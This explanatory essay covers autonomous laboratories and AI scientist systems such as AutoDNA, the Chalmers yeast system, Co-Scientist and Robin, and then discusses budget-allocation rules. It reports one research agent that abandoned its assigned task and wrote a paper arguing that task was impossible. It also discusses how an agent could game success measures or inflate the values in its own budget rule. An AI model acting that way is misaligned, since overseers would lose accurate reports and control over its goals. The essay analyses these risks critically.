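Language models have shown other weaknesses on harder problems. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 25-variable catalyst search in which a language model competed with human experts, with 160 experiments each. The model concentrated on a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The experts explored more widely and found a catalyst that was more active on average, but they spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning, while the model spent about one hour.

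Möller and colleagues therefore combine the two methods. Their agent sets up a Bayesian optimiser, lets it choose the routine experiments and steps in when something needs interpretation. In a five-day chemistry campaign, the combined system raised a reaction's yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments. In another campaign, it tried to adjust a liquid so that droplets would meet a surface at 65 degrees. The agent noticed and corrected a measurement fault partway through, but the best result was 67.8 degrees. It concluded that the available ingredients probably could not reach the target and recommended changing them, whereas a Bayesian optimiser on its own would have kept searching among the same ingredients.

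## AutoDNA and the work people still do

In the GPT-5 experiment, Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' procedures. At AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in China, AI agents do that work too. A user types a request, and the agents plan the experiment, write code for the machines and check the results. The team described the system in Nature on 4 November 2026. Its main demonstration took about eight days and 11,382 equipment operations. People still had to supply and maintain the laboratory and step in when the hardware failed.

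### From a typed request to robot movements

AutoDNA uses more than 20 types of instrument, including heaters, centrifuges and a DNA sequencer. Robotic arms and pipettes move samples between them. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Nature paper, describes how six agents share the work.

In one test, a user asked the system to check eight samples for a genetic sequence. The user named the method, asked for a reading of the samples' glow every five minutes and defined any reading above 3,000 as positive. A planning agent divided the work into mixing the reagents, keeping them warm and measuring the glow. For harder requests, a second agent searches the scientific literature, and a third rules out plans that need reagents the laboratory doesn't have.

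A programming agent then wrote the code, and an execution agent ran it on the instruments and returned the measurements. The planning agent reported five positive samples, the same result people got by hand. When results fall short of the goal, a sixth agent suggests possible reasons and the planning agent revises the procedure. These hypotheses are about improving a procedure, not choosing a scientific question.

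The programming agent can control so many machines because AutoDNA describes them all in the same way. It extracts each instrument's functions from the technical manual and turns them into simple commands, explained in ordinary language. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools tubes, has one command to set the temperature and another to start. Without these descriptions, the programming agent wrote only an outline that no machine could run, but with them it wrote working code. It also added a step missing from the plan, closing the tubes during heating, and detected that it had left out a transfer of reagents, without which the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells.

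Many laboratories have to solve this problem separately for each machine. According to Scientific American, the A-Lab's team once had to attach a fake finger to an instrument so that the robots could start it. Anthropic and its collaborators have released the Model Hardware Standard, which is meant to give instruments a common interface. If manufacturers adopted it, laboratories would have less of this work to do and agents could move between laboratories more easily, but physical problems such as jammed tubes would remain.

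### Four demonstrations

The first demonstration was to improve a method of making DNA with an enzyme. The enzyme adds one letter of the genetic code to a growing strand, along with a chemical block that prevents a second addition. Another reaction removes the block, and the cycle repeats. The user asked for the highest yield in the shortest time, with yield taking priority.

In the 2025 version of the experiment, the agents changed the washing liquid, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. The share of strands that gained the correct letter in each cycle rose from 93% to 98%. For an eight-letter strand, that increase raises the chance of getting every letter right from 56% to 85%. The agents then tried a shorter reaction time, saw the yield fall slightly and stopped.

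Nobody gave the agents a list of variables to adjust, so they had more control over the search space than the optimiser in most self-driving laboratories. The user still set the objective and decided how to trade yield against time. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) reports that the final yields in the Nature paper were comparable to those experts had achieved.

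In the second demonstration, AutoDNA ran several procedures at once and finished them 3.2 times faster. The 2025 tests suggest that the gain depends heavily on how similar the procedures are. When AutoDNA merged closely related DNA-making procedures, one pipette with several tips could fill many tubes in a single movement, and the time fell from 1,435 minutes to 399. When three users requested different experiments, the time fell from 473 minutes to 304, a saving of 36%. In that test, one experiment needed a heater that another was using, so the programming agent rewrote its code to use a thermal cycler instead.

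This scheduling is a limited form of resource allocation. AutoDNA can assign an experiment a machine and a time, but it doesn't evaluate whether the experiment is worth running.

In the third demonstration, AutoDNA searched a DNA sample for a cancer-related mutation and found KRAS G13D. *Yapay zekanın yönettiği laboratuvar ilk deneyinde kanser izini buldu*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, notes that clinical tests had already identified the mutation. AutoDNA's result could therefore be confirmed, but it revealed nothing new about the sample.

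### Storing a sentence in DNA

The fourth and longest demonstration was to store the 46-byte sentence "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change" in DNA and read it back. Software can translate digital data into a sequence of DNA's four letters, A, C, G and T.

The agents split the message across 78 strands of eight letters each. In the design that Wu, Wang and colleagues describe, four letters give the strand's position in the message, three carry data and one helps correct errors. The position letters are needed because the strands float together in a liquid and the sequencer reads them in no particular order.

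AutoDNA made the strands with the procedure it had developed earlier and stored them in a refrigerator. It then prepared them for sequencing by attaching extra DNA, copying them and removing impurities. Finally, the planning agent converted the sequences back into text. AutoDNA made all 78 strands and recovered the sentence exactly.

The 11,382 operations work out at about one a minute for eight days. An operation here is a single command to an instrument, such as setting a temperature or moving a tube. The 2025 version reported a run of 9,365 operations in just under seven days.

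In the 2025 tests, an average success rate of 97.7% per letter left about 83% of eight-letter strands complete and correct. The sequencer could still recover the message because there were many copies of each strand and most were correct. Longer strands would be much harder to make this way, since only about 10% of 100-letter strands would be correct at the same success rate. A laboratory that made longer DNA on request would also need to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

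The run shows that AutoDNA can coordinate a long and varied procedure, which is difficult. It is weaker evidence of AutoDNA's ability to do research, because the team already knew the right answer. If the sentence had come back garbled, they would have known at once that something had gone wrong, but most experiments don't have such a convenient check.

### What people did

People restocked the reagents and disposable parts, removed the waste and maintained the instruments. Sözcü reports that they also supervised the laboratory while it was running. The reagent agent can plan to use only what is in stock, so the people who stock the laboratory also limit what it can do.

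The team recorded 14 hardware errors. AutoDNA recovered from eight without help, and a person had to deal with the other six. If all 14 occurred during the storage run, there was an average of one error every 813 operations, and a person had to intervene once every 1,897 operations, or every 32 hours.

This account is more informative than the 2025 one, in which Wu, Wang and colleagues said the storage run had needed no manual intervention apart from restocking. At the later rate, a run of 9,365 operations would have needed about five repairs. The earlier run may have been unusually smooth, or the team may have counted interventions differently.

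Six repairs in eight days is not much work, but the laboratory needs somebody who can do them at any hour. Other automated projects have small teams too. At the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, one automation engineer and one microbiologist run a $1 million system that isolates microbes from the guts of cattle, according to Scientific American.

### How small errors add up

A machine that works 99.99% of the time sounds reliable, but it probably won't get through 11,382 operations without a failure. Suppose that every operation has the same chance p of stopping the run, that failures are independent of one another, and that nobody is there to fix them. The chance of completing n operations is then:

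P = (1 − p)ⁿ

For a run as long as AutoDNA's, this gives:

| Chance that an operation stops the run | Chance of completing 11,382 operations |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 88,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

AutoDNA's six interventions correspond to a failure rate of about 1 in 1,900. At that rate, the chance of finishing the storage run without human help would be about 1 in 400. For a 90% chance, the rate would have to be 57 times lower, about 1 in 108,000.

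Better recovery would have the same effect as fewer errors. AutoDNA recovered from 57% of its errors without help. If it still made 14 errors per run, it would have to recover from more than 99% of them to have a 90% chance of finishing alone.

These figures are rough, partly because they come from a single run. Six interventions in one run is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 2 to 13 per run. Even at the low end of that range, AutoDNA would finish without help only about 11% of the time.

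The assumption that failures are independent is also too simple. A worn gripper might drop several tubes in a row, and some operations are harder than others. If failures come in clusters, more runs will be free of them than the formula predicts, and the remaining runs will have more failures each. A designer can reduce the damage by saving samples at intermediate stages, so that a failure on the seventh day doesn't force the laboratory to start over.

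The calculation leaves out errors that nobody notices. A jammed tube usually stops the machine, but a pipette that draws up air instead of liquid may not. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint, lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems in biological laboratories. Unlike a breakdown, these can distort later experiments, as can errors like the A-Lab's misread X-ray patterns. AutoDNA's eight successful recoveries are encouraging, but they can include only errors that the system or its operators detected.

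### Repairing a laboratory from a distance

People can make some repairs remotely. When a fault stops the A-Lab at night, the graduate student who gets the alert can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix it, according to Scientific American. This works best when the repair needs only a new command, such as telling a robot to try again. It is harder when something has to be picked up, such as a vial that has rolled across the table.

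At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, Ziheng Wu and colleagues gave operators direct control of a robotic arm for repairs of this kind. The operator watches video from a camera on the arm's wrist and steers with a 3D mouse, a knob that can be pushed, pulled, tilted and twisted. The dropped vial was the most demanding of the three faults the team staged, because the operator had to move the arm in every direction and tilt it to grasp the vial.

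The team compared two ways of controlling the arm. In one, the knob controlled all six kinds of movement. In the other, it controlled four, and separate keys tilted the arm. Operators tended to finish faster with the separate keys and rotated the arm less, probably because they were less likely to tilt it by accident while trying to move it sideways.

A second experiment tested whether showing operators a path to follow helped them. Without one, they headed more directly for the target and accepted more risk. With a path, their behaviour depended on the kind of guidance. However, everyone did the unguided trials first, so practice could explain some of the difference. Both experiments had few participants, and the team treats the results as exploratory.

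Ziheng Wu and colleagues also demonstrated the arm in a working self-driving laboratory, but they did not measure how much running time it saved. A laboratory like AutoDNA might benefit considerably, since one operator could cover several sites and deal with a fault in minutes instead of travelling. The operator would still need a working camera, a reliable connection and an arm that could reach the problem. If the arm broke, somebody would have to go to the laboratory.

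## Laboratories that choose their own hypotheses

AutoDNA's agents devised their own procedures, but a user set the goal. Choosing the next test toward a given goal is a different task from choosing what to investigate. If the goal is yield, for example, software can score every option on the same scale. A chemist deciding whether to work on dyes or batteries has no such scale, because the two projects would produce different kinds of results.

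Newer language models can use earlier results to choose the next test, but this does not let them choose the goal. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026), an agent searching for interventions that change how cells look made 53% more discoveries when it had access to earlier results than when it did not, but its goal stayed the same.

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes three abilities an AI scientist needs: carrying out a given workflow, choosing measurements from a given set, and designing its own experiments. It tests the third with 52 tasks based on real laboratory records and scores each report against a hidden answer. A test like this can't assess how an AI chooses its questions, because a question nobody has investigated has no recorded answer.

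Forming a hypothesis falls between designing an experiment and choosing a field of research. King contrasts his team's yeast robot, Adam, with its successor, Eve. Adam chose experiments that would decide between competing explanations, while Eve searched for promising drugs. King considers Eve the ancestor of self-driving laboratories and uses "AI Scientist" for systems that, like Adam, also form and revise hypotheses.

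### From 60,000 facts to 1,933 hypotheses

King's team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has since combined the two approaches. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates hypotheses about baker's yeast and tests them with Eve's robots.

The system starts with about 60,000 facts from public databases, such as which yeast strains are unusually sensitive to lithium. A program uses inductive logic programming to find patterns in these facts and express them as logical rules. It produced 735 rules, each describing a group of strains with something in common.

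The system then links the rules to levels of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, which an earlier study had measured in 4,678 strains that each lacked one gene. A statistical model gives each rule a weight for each amino acid, based on how strongly membership in the rule's group is associated with a high or low level of that amino acid. For example, strains sensitive to lithium tend to contain less arginine, which suggests that adding arginine would make yeast more resistant to lithium. After discarding pairs of rules and amino acids with a weight of zero, the system had 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids.

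The system used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, only after this point. One agent explained the hypothesis and drafted several experimental plans, a second picked the best, and a third turned it into a machine-readable file. If the file didn't match the hypothesis or the laboratory's limits, the system tried again, up to three times.

Robots mixed the ingredients and grew the yeast for 20 hours while an instrument tracked how cloudy the liquid became, which shows how much yeast it contains. Cold methanol then stopped the cells' chemistry, and a mass spectrometer measured the molecules inside them. The second measurement matters because yeast doesn't always absorb what is added to the liquid, and a hypothesis about arginine in the cell can be tested only if the cell absorbs it.

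### Arginine with caffeine, and lysine with sugar

One rule linked low arginine to caffeine resistance in yeast, so the system predicted that adding arginine would make caffeine more harmful. The robots grew the yeast with neither substance, with each one alone and with both.

If the two substances act independently, their effects should multiply. Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53.4%, and arginine alone reduced it by 2.5% for each millimole per litre (mM). Yeast given caffeine and 1 mM of arginine should therefore reach 0.466 × 0.975, or about 45%, of normal growth. In the fitted model, the combination reduced growth by a further 19% per mM, which brings growth at 1 mM to about 37% of normal. The arginine level inside the cells also rose, as it should if the hypothesis is correct.

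Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest a plausible mechanism. Caffeine inhibits TORC1, a group of proteins that helps control growth, and TORC1's activity is closely tied to arginine. They describe the interaction as previously uncharacterised.

The lysine prediction failed. The rule linked high lysine to poor survival in a 30% sucrose solution, which draws water out of cells, so adding lysine should have made the sugar more harmful. The cells did take up more lysine, but they coped better with the sugar. Growth was 8.9% higher per mM than expected from the separate effects, a large and statistically clear difference.

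A likely reason is that the rules describe correlations. If deleting a gene both raises lysine and makes the cell more sensitive to sugar, strains with high lysine will do badly in sugar even if lysine itself is protective. The experiment was worth running because adding lysine to a normal strain separates the two effects.

The system tested nine hypotheses in all:

| Added substance | Stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Result |
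|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine | Sucrose | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear effect |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear effect |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear effect |

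The paper's own summary gives the opposite signs for glutamate and formic acid, but the prediction fails either way.

Of the six hypotheses with a clear effect, three predicted its direction correctly, as many as guessing would get on average. Six is a small sample, so the rules may be better than guessing, but the experiments don't show that they are.

For each hypothesis, the system also tested a control, an amino acid that its model had not linked to the stress. In each of the first seven experiments in the table, the control significantly changed the yeast's resistance. Alanine, for instance, reduced growth in caffeine by 31.6% at 5 mM, about half the effect of the same dose of arginine. Interactions between amino acids and stress seem to be common in this yeast, so finding some is weak evidence that the software can pick them out better than chance. Testing randomly chosen pairs alongside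 the software's choices would have shown whether it can.

### A second round

The aminoadipate hypothesis came from the system's own data. After the glutamate prediction failed, software ranked the molecules in the cells by how well they predicted growth in formic acid. It picked aminoadipate, the highest-ranked molecule the laboratory had, and the robots tested it. Growth in formic acid was 7% higher per mM of aminoadipate than the two compounds' separate effects would predict.

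Brunnsåker and colleagues call this a partial rescue, but caution that both substances are highly toxic on their own. For example, if each cut growth by 90% and their effects were independent, the two together would leave 1% of normal growth. Measured growth of 3% would then look like a threefold improvement, although the yeast would still grow less than with formic acid alone.

The system didn't need a new experiment for the last hypothesis in the table. Proline had been the control in the aminoadipate test, so the database already held the relevant measurements. They showed no loss of resistance, so the system could give the hypothesis a lower priority. Checking hypotheses against existing data is a modest ability, but it is useful in a laboratory that generates far more hypotheses than it can test.

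### What people selected, moved and checked

People chose to study yeast, selected the databases, and included only facts about things the laboratory could change or measure. They also decided what form a testable hypothesis should take.

It is less clear who chose the five amino acids in the first seven experiments. According to Brunnsåker and colleagues, the software took the hypothesis with the highest weight for each amino acid. The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that researchers selected the hypotheses. Both could be true if people picked the amino acids and the software picked the hypotheses. However, arginine and glutamate had two hypotheses each, so taking the top one for each amino acid can't fully explain the selection.

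Staff prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, carried some plates between machines, and transferred files between computers that weren't connected. They also checked every experimental plan for safety before the robots ran it.

Brunnsåker and colleagues say that people need to provide no intellectual input beyond defining the system's scope and limits. This fairly describes the individual steps, but by defining the scope, people determined most of what the system could discover. King, the senior author, told The Brighter Side that human scientists remain essential for setting research priorities.

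### Co-Scientist and Robin

Two systems with a much wider scope appeared in Nature on 19 May 2026: Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Both use several agents to propose hypotheses and experiments, but people ran the laboratory work.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system that starts from a research goal. Some of its agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates and ranks them with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. It develops the best ones further and gives a scientist the final proposal.

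Google's Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Some showed promise against leukaemia cells grown in the laboratory. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that expert scientists guided this work and decided which experiments to prioritise. Researchers also used lab-grown liver tissue to confirm some of the targets the system proposed for treating liver fibrosis, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)*.

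In a third test, Co-Scientist proposed a mechanism by which bacteria pass on genes involved in antibiotic resistance. Collaborators at Imperial College London had already discovered the mechanism but not yet published it. The result is good evidence that the system can produce a correct explanation it could not simply have looked up. It is weaker evidence that the system can choose research questions, because human researchers had already decided that this one was worth studying.

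FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Robin reviewed the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. People tested ten of the molecules it suggested, and Robin's analysis found that one, Y-27632, increased the clearing of debris. Robin then proposed an experiment to find out why, and a second set of drugs to test. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma.

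Human analysts confirmed Robin's conclusions from the raw data, according to Clinical Laboratory International. The validation was in cells, and nobody has yet shown that ripasudil helps patients with this disease. Robin's developers told The Scientist (*An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*) that the discovery was not a "move 37" moment, a reference to AlphaGo's startlingly original move in a 2016 game of Go.

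### Agents with six days and a research question

Experiments in AI research run on computers, so an agent can carry out a whole project without anyone to handle samples. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents handle open questions taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the researchers who had written the papers could judge the results.

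One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a certain kind of model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using that model, and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People repaired one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

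The original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector 1 out of 6. Their reasons were mostly about scientific judgement:

- The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and did not justify their choices.
- The conclusions went beyond the evidence. The detector agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would.
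- The papers contributed little that was new.
- The writing was so dense and heavily qualified that the reviewers struggled to tell what mattered.

The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the personality agent settled on a method after five hours, though it had planned 42 hours of exploration. The detector agent dropped six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried a new one, though it had more than 100 hours left. Instead, it changed its aim and wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for wasn't possible.

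Criticism didn't help the agents much. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats. Neither started over, even though their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance.

Both agents also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the same budget in just over two days, most of it before testing its main idea on a larger scale. This run improved on the first by using real-world data, but the other weaknesses were much the same.

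Two projects are too few to show what agents can do in general. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The instructions also required a paper, which may have encouraged the detector agent to write up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their team were already sceptical of rapid self-improvement by AI, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. Still, the reviewers' objections are specific, and the AI reviewers raised many of them too.

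### Setting an agenda or searching a given area

Software can arguably already set part of a research agenda. Nobody at Chalmers wrote the hypothesis about aminoadipate, and FutureHouse gave Robin a disease without specifying a mechanism. New questions can also come from searching existing knowledge. King recalls that in 1986 Don Swanson connected research on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had linked fish oil to the syndrome. No human can read enough to find every such connection.

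Human scientists also work within limits. A doctoral student usually joins a laboratory that already has a subject, equipment and a grant. Few students would count as setting their own agenda if that required choosing the research area too.

A student can argue that the laboratory is studying the wrong thing, but the Chalmers software can only combine the terms in its database, so it could never propose studying a different organism or measuring something new. King regards getting a machine to invent concepts that its designers did not specify as an old and unsolved problem. Language models can propose a wider range of questions because they can draw on anything in the literature. The harder part for them is deciding which question is worth pursuing.

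None of these systems has a convincing way to decide which questions matter most. The Chalmers system ranks hypotheses by the strength of a statistical association, which does not measure how useful the answer would be. Co-Scientist relies on the judgement of other agents. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers could find the flaws in a project but could not tell which ones mattered most. The experiment used different models in a different field, but it is a reason to want evidence that whichever question wins a debate between agents is also the most important one.

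The detector agent in a sense chose its own question, and the one it chose was easier. A laboratory that measured success by the number of questions answered would reward this choice. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed loop* (2026) warns that uncritical reuse of AI-generated results could also narrow what science investigates, and argues for fast systems that stay tied to human priorities.

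On present evidence, software can choose hypotheses within an area that people have defined, and that area has grown from nutrients and stresses in yeast to a whole disease. Nobody has shown that software can choose the area well. To test this directly, researchers could give a system a laboratory but no topic, then ask experts to compare its questions with those of human researchers without telling them which were which.

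Brunnsåker and colleagues propose choosing the hypotheses that would yield the most information per run of their system. This would help the system get through its 1,933 hypotheses, but an experiment can yield as much information about a trivial question as about an important one.

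## How a laboratory could allocate its own budget

A laboratory that chose experiments only for the information they yield would ignore what the answers are worth and what the experiments cost. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, combines these considerations in one rule for self-driving laboratories. The laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score:

Score = expected benefit + η × information − λ × cost − κ × risk

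The expected benefit is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In a search for a better recipe, this could be the expected improvement. Information is how much the result should reduce the laboratory's uncertainty, measured in bits. Seeing the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. Cost covers reagents, instrument time and labour. Risk is the harm an experiment might do, such as a fire, weighted by its probability. The Greek letters are weights that convert everything to the same unit, so η might be in dollars per bit.

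Li offers the rule as an outline, so a laboratory would have to supply all the numbers. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI for Science in Space* that a laboratory choosing a trial must also consider the probability that it can carry out the trial and interpret the result with the resources it has. If one trial in five fails, for instance, the expected benefit falls by a fifth, while the cost stays much the same.

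### From a score to a budget

The weight on cost, λ, turns the score into a spending rule. If value and cost are both in dollars and λ is 1, an experiment scores above zero when its expected value exceeds its cost. A laboratory that can't afford every such experiment raises λ until those still scoring above zero fit its budget. λ is then the minimum expected return per dollar for any project, whatever its field.

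Suppose a laboratory has $100,000 for three projects and will spend it in two rounds of $50,000. Each trial either succeeds or fails, and people have put a dollar value on a success in each project. In each round, the equipment can handle at most ten catalyst trials, six battery trials and four enzyme trials.

| | Catalyst | Battery | Enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one trial | $2,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
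| Value of a success | $5,000 | $22,000 | $50,000 |
| Record so far | 12 successes in 20 trials | 9 in 30 | 1 in 4 |
| Estimated chance of success | 60% | 30% | 25% |
| Expected benefit | $3,000 | $6,600 | $12,500 |
| Information, at $20,000 per bit | $700 | $470 | $3,000 |
| Risk | −$100 | −$300 | −$500 |
| Total before cost | $3,600 | $6,770 | $15,000 |
| Total per dollar of cost | 1.80 | 1.35 | 1.50 |

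A trial adds less information when the laboratory already has more results of the same kind. A fifth enzyme trial adds about 0.15 bits, while a 31st battery trial adds about 0.02 bits.

A λ of 1.5 fits the budget. At 1.6, only the catalyst trials qualify and $30,000 is left unspent. At 1.4, the enzyme trials also qualify and the total cost is $60,000, which exceeds the budget. At 1.5, the laboratory runs all ten catalyst trials for $20,000 and spends the other $30,000 on three enzyme trials, leaving nothing for the battery project. Without the information term, the battery project would have received the $30,000, because a battery trial offers $1.26 per dollar after risk and an enzyme trial offers $1.20.

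Suppose six of the ten catalyst trials succeed, which leaves the catalyst estimate at 60%. The laboratory adds the new enzyme results to the enzyme record and recalculates. It also drops the information term, because there is no third round in which to use what it learns.

| Enzyme successes in three trials | Chance of this beforehand | New estimate for enzymes | Second-round spending |
|---|---|---|---|
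| 0 | 50% | 14% | Catalyst $20,000, battery $30,000 |
| 1 | 30% | 29% | Catalyst $20,000, enzyme $30,000 |
| 2 or 3 | 20% | 43% or 57% | Enzyme $40,000, catalyst $10,000 |

Three failures move $30,000 from enzymes to batteries, and two successes move $10,000 from catalysts to enzymes. (If the true success rate were exactly 25%, the chance of three failures would be 42%. It is 50% here because the laboratory is unsure of the rate.)

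### The multi-armed bandit

The example is a small multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds, and each coin played can win money and also gives information about that machine's odds. The gambler must therefore balance exploitation and exploration, as in Bayesian optimisation.

The laboratory runs the three enzyme trials in the first round partly to learn about enzymes. Adjusted for risk, they offer $36,000 in benefits, $1,800 less than the $37,800 offered by the six battery trials they displace. But the results let the laboratory abandon the enzyme project if it fails and expand it if it succeeds, which raises the expected benefit of the second round from $66,800 to about $75,600. The overall gain is about $7,000. If there were only one round, the laboratory would gain nothing from learning and should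 choose the battery trials.

Some problems of this kind have an exact solution. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) starts from a puzzle in economics. A player faces closed boxes, each with a known price for opening it and known odds of various rewards, and may keep only the best reward found. The solution gives each box a fair value, which is the smallest reward already in hand that would make opening the box not worthwhile. The player opens the box with the highest fair value and stops once the best reward found at least equals the fair value of every unopened box.

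A $10,000 experiment with a 20% chance of a result worth $100,000 has a fair value of $50,000. If the laboratory already had a result worth $50,000, a 20% chance of gaining another $50,000 would be worth exactly the $10,000 cost. A $100 experiment with a 50% chance of a $1,000 result has a fair value of $800. Ranking by benefit per dollar would still put the $100 experiment first, because it returns an expected $5 per dollar, compared with $2 for the other. Xie and colleagues note that this popular ranking can perform arbitrarily badly, because it can lead a laboratory to spend too much on cheap tests of little value.

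The right ranking depends on the laboratory's goal. Fair values are the better guide in a search for one best recipe, because only the best result counts. In the three-project example the successes add up, so benefit per dollar works well. Fair values also work under a limit on average spending. Xie and colleagues prove that the same strategy remains optimal if the laboratory multiplies the costs by a suitable λ, which is larger for smaller budgets. The proof assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, which is often untrue of experiments.

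### What self-optimising funding needs

In the example, the laboratory reallocated money based on results, but its spending rule stayed the same. Funding is self-optimising when the laboratory also changes that rule based on measured results, without a person making the change. For example, it might find that trials chosen for their information rarely affect its later decisions, and reduce the $20,000 it credits per bit of information. It would need at least six things to do this well.

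1. An agreed measure of value. If people had valued an enzyme success at $40,000 instead of $50,000, the first-round money for enzymes would have gone to batteries. No experiment can show which figure is right.
2. Feedback soon enough to learn from. The second round could improve on the first only because the enzyme results had arrived.
3. A way to compare unlike projects. Dollars can do this for catalysts and batteries that a company means to sell, but it is much harder to price a better explanation of how yeast responds to caffeine.
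4. Protection against gaming. Li cites Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being reliable once it becomes a target. An agent that runs the enzyme project and also defines success could improve its record by lowering the standard. Li rates evaluators by their independence, their reliability and their contact with the physical world, and considers a language model's evaluation of its own work weak on independence.
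5. Authority to spend. A legal person has to let the software use the money and set a limit.
6. A rule for stopping. Otherwise a laboratory will tend to spend whatever it has.

For the last of these, Xie, Cai and colleagues propose ending a search when no untried experiment has an expected improvement worth its cost (*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, 2025). They prove that this rule, combined with either of two methods of choosing experiments, does at least as well on average, after costs, as stopping after the first experiment. This guarantee is modest, but many common stopping rules fail to meet it in practice. After three enzyme failures, another trial would cost $10,000 for an expected benefit of about $7,100, so the laboratory should stop the project even if it had nothing else to fund, unless the information had some later use.

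Gaming is harder to prevent when the software can rewrite the budget rule, because the easiest way to raise a laboratory's measured value is to raise the value it assigns to a success. People therefore have to prevent the software from changing some parts of the rule, including the values and the definition of success, and let it adjust only the rest. The laboratory would then optimise itself for a purpose that somebody else had set.

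### Payoffs that are rare, late and very large

A fourth project might offer $10,000 trials, each with a 1% chance of a result worth $2 million. The expected benefit is $20,000 per trial, or $2 per dollar spent, which is better than any of the other three. But a laboratory that spent its whole $100,000 on this project would have a 90% chance of getting nothing.

The laboratory would also learn very little from the failures. Suppose the true chance of success might be 0.25% instead, which would make the project worth only 50 cents per dollar spent. Even 100 failures in a row, at a cost of $1 million, would not show which estimate was right, because such a run has a 37% chance of happening if the project is worth funding and a 78% chance if it is not. The laboratory would have to rely almost entirely on its initial estimate, because it could not afford enough attempts to correct it.

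Long delays between a discovery and its use also make budgeting difficult. In 1969 Thomas Brock and Hudson Freeze described a bacterium from a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park. An enzyme from it became a standard tool for copying DNA in the late 1980s. A laboratory that reviewed its projects every quarter would have gone more than 70 quarters without seeing that return. It also could not have sensibly estimated the value of success at the start, because the copying method did not exist yet.

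A laboratory could instead judge projects by early signs of success, such as citations or promising preliminary results. These arrive sooner, but they are easier to game and may favour familiar work. It could also discount its own estimates less and wait longer before cutting a project, though this protects hopeless projects as well as promising ones.

The simplest defence is to keep part of the budget outside the scoring system. The three-project laboratory might reserve $20,000 for work that no formula can rank. Somebody or something must still decide where that money goes. Two proposals for funding human scientists would allocate money with little central judgement.

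### Letting scientists pass the money on

In 2014, Johan Bollen of Indiana University and colleagues proposed a system they later called self-organised funding. Every eligible scientist receives the same basic sum each year without applying. Each must then give colleagues of their choice a fixed share of everything they received the previous year, including money from other scientists.

If the basic sum is $100,000 and the share given away is 50%, then once the system has settled down, a scientist whom nobody supports receives $100,000, gives away $50,000 and keeps $50,000. One who attracts $300,000 from colleagues receives $400,000, gives away $200,000 and keeps $200,000. The average scientist keeps $100,000, so the scheme costs the funder no more than equal grants would. Many separate judgements determine who receives money, and well-supported scientists have more to give.

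Bollen's team simulated the scheme by assuming that scientists would fund the people they cite. The resulting distribution resembled that of existing US grants, which suggests that the scheme could produce a similar pattern with much less paperwork. However, scientists may choose differently when they are giving away money than when they are citing papers.

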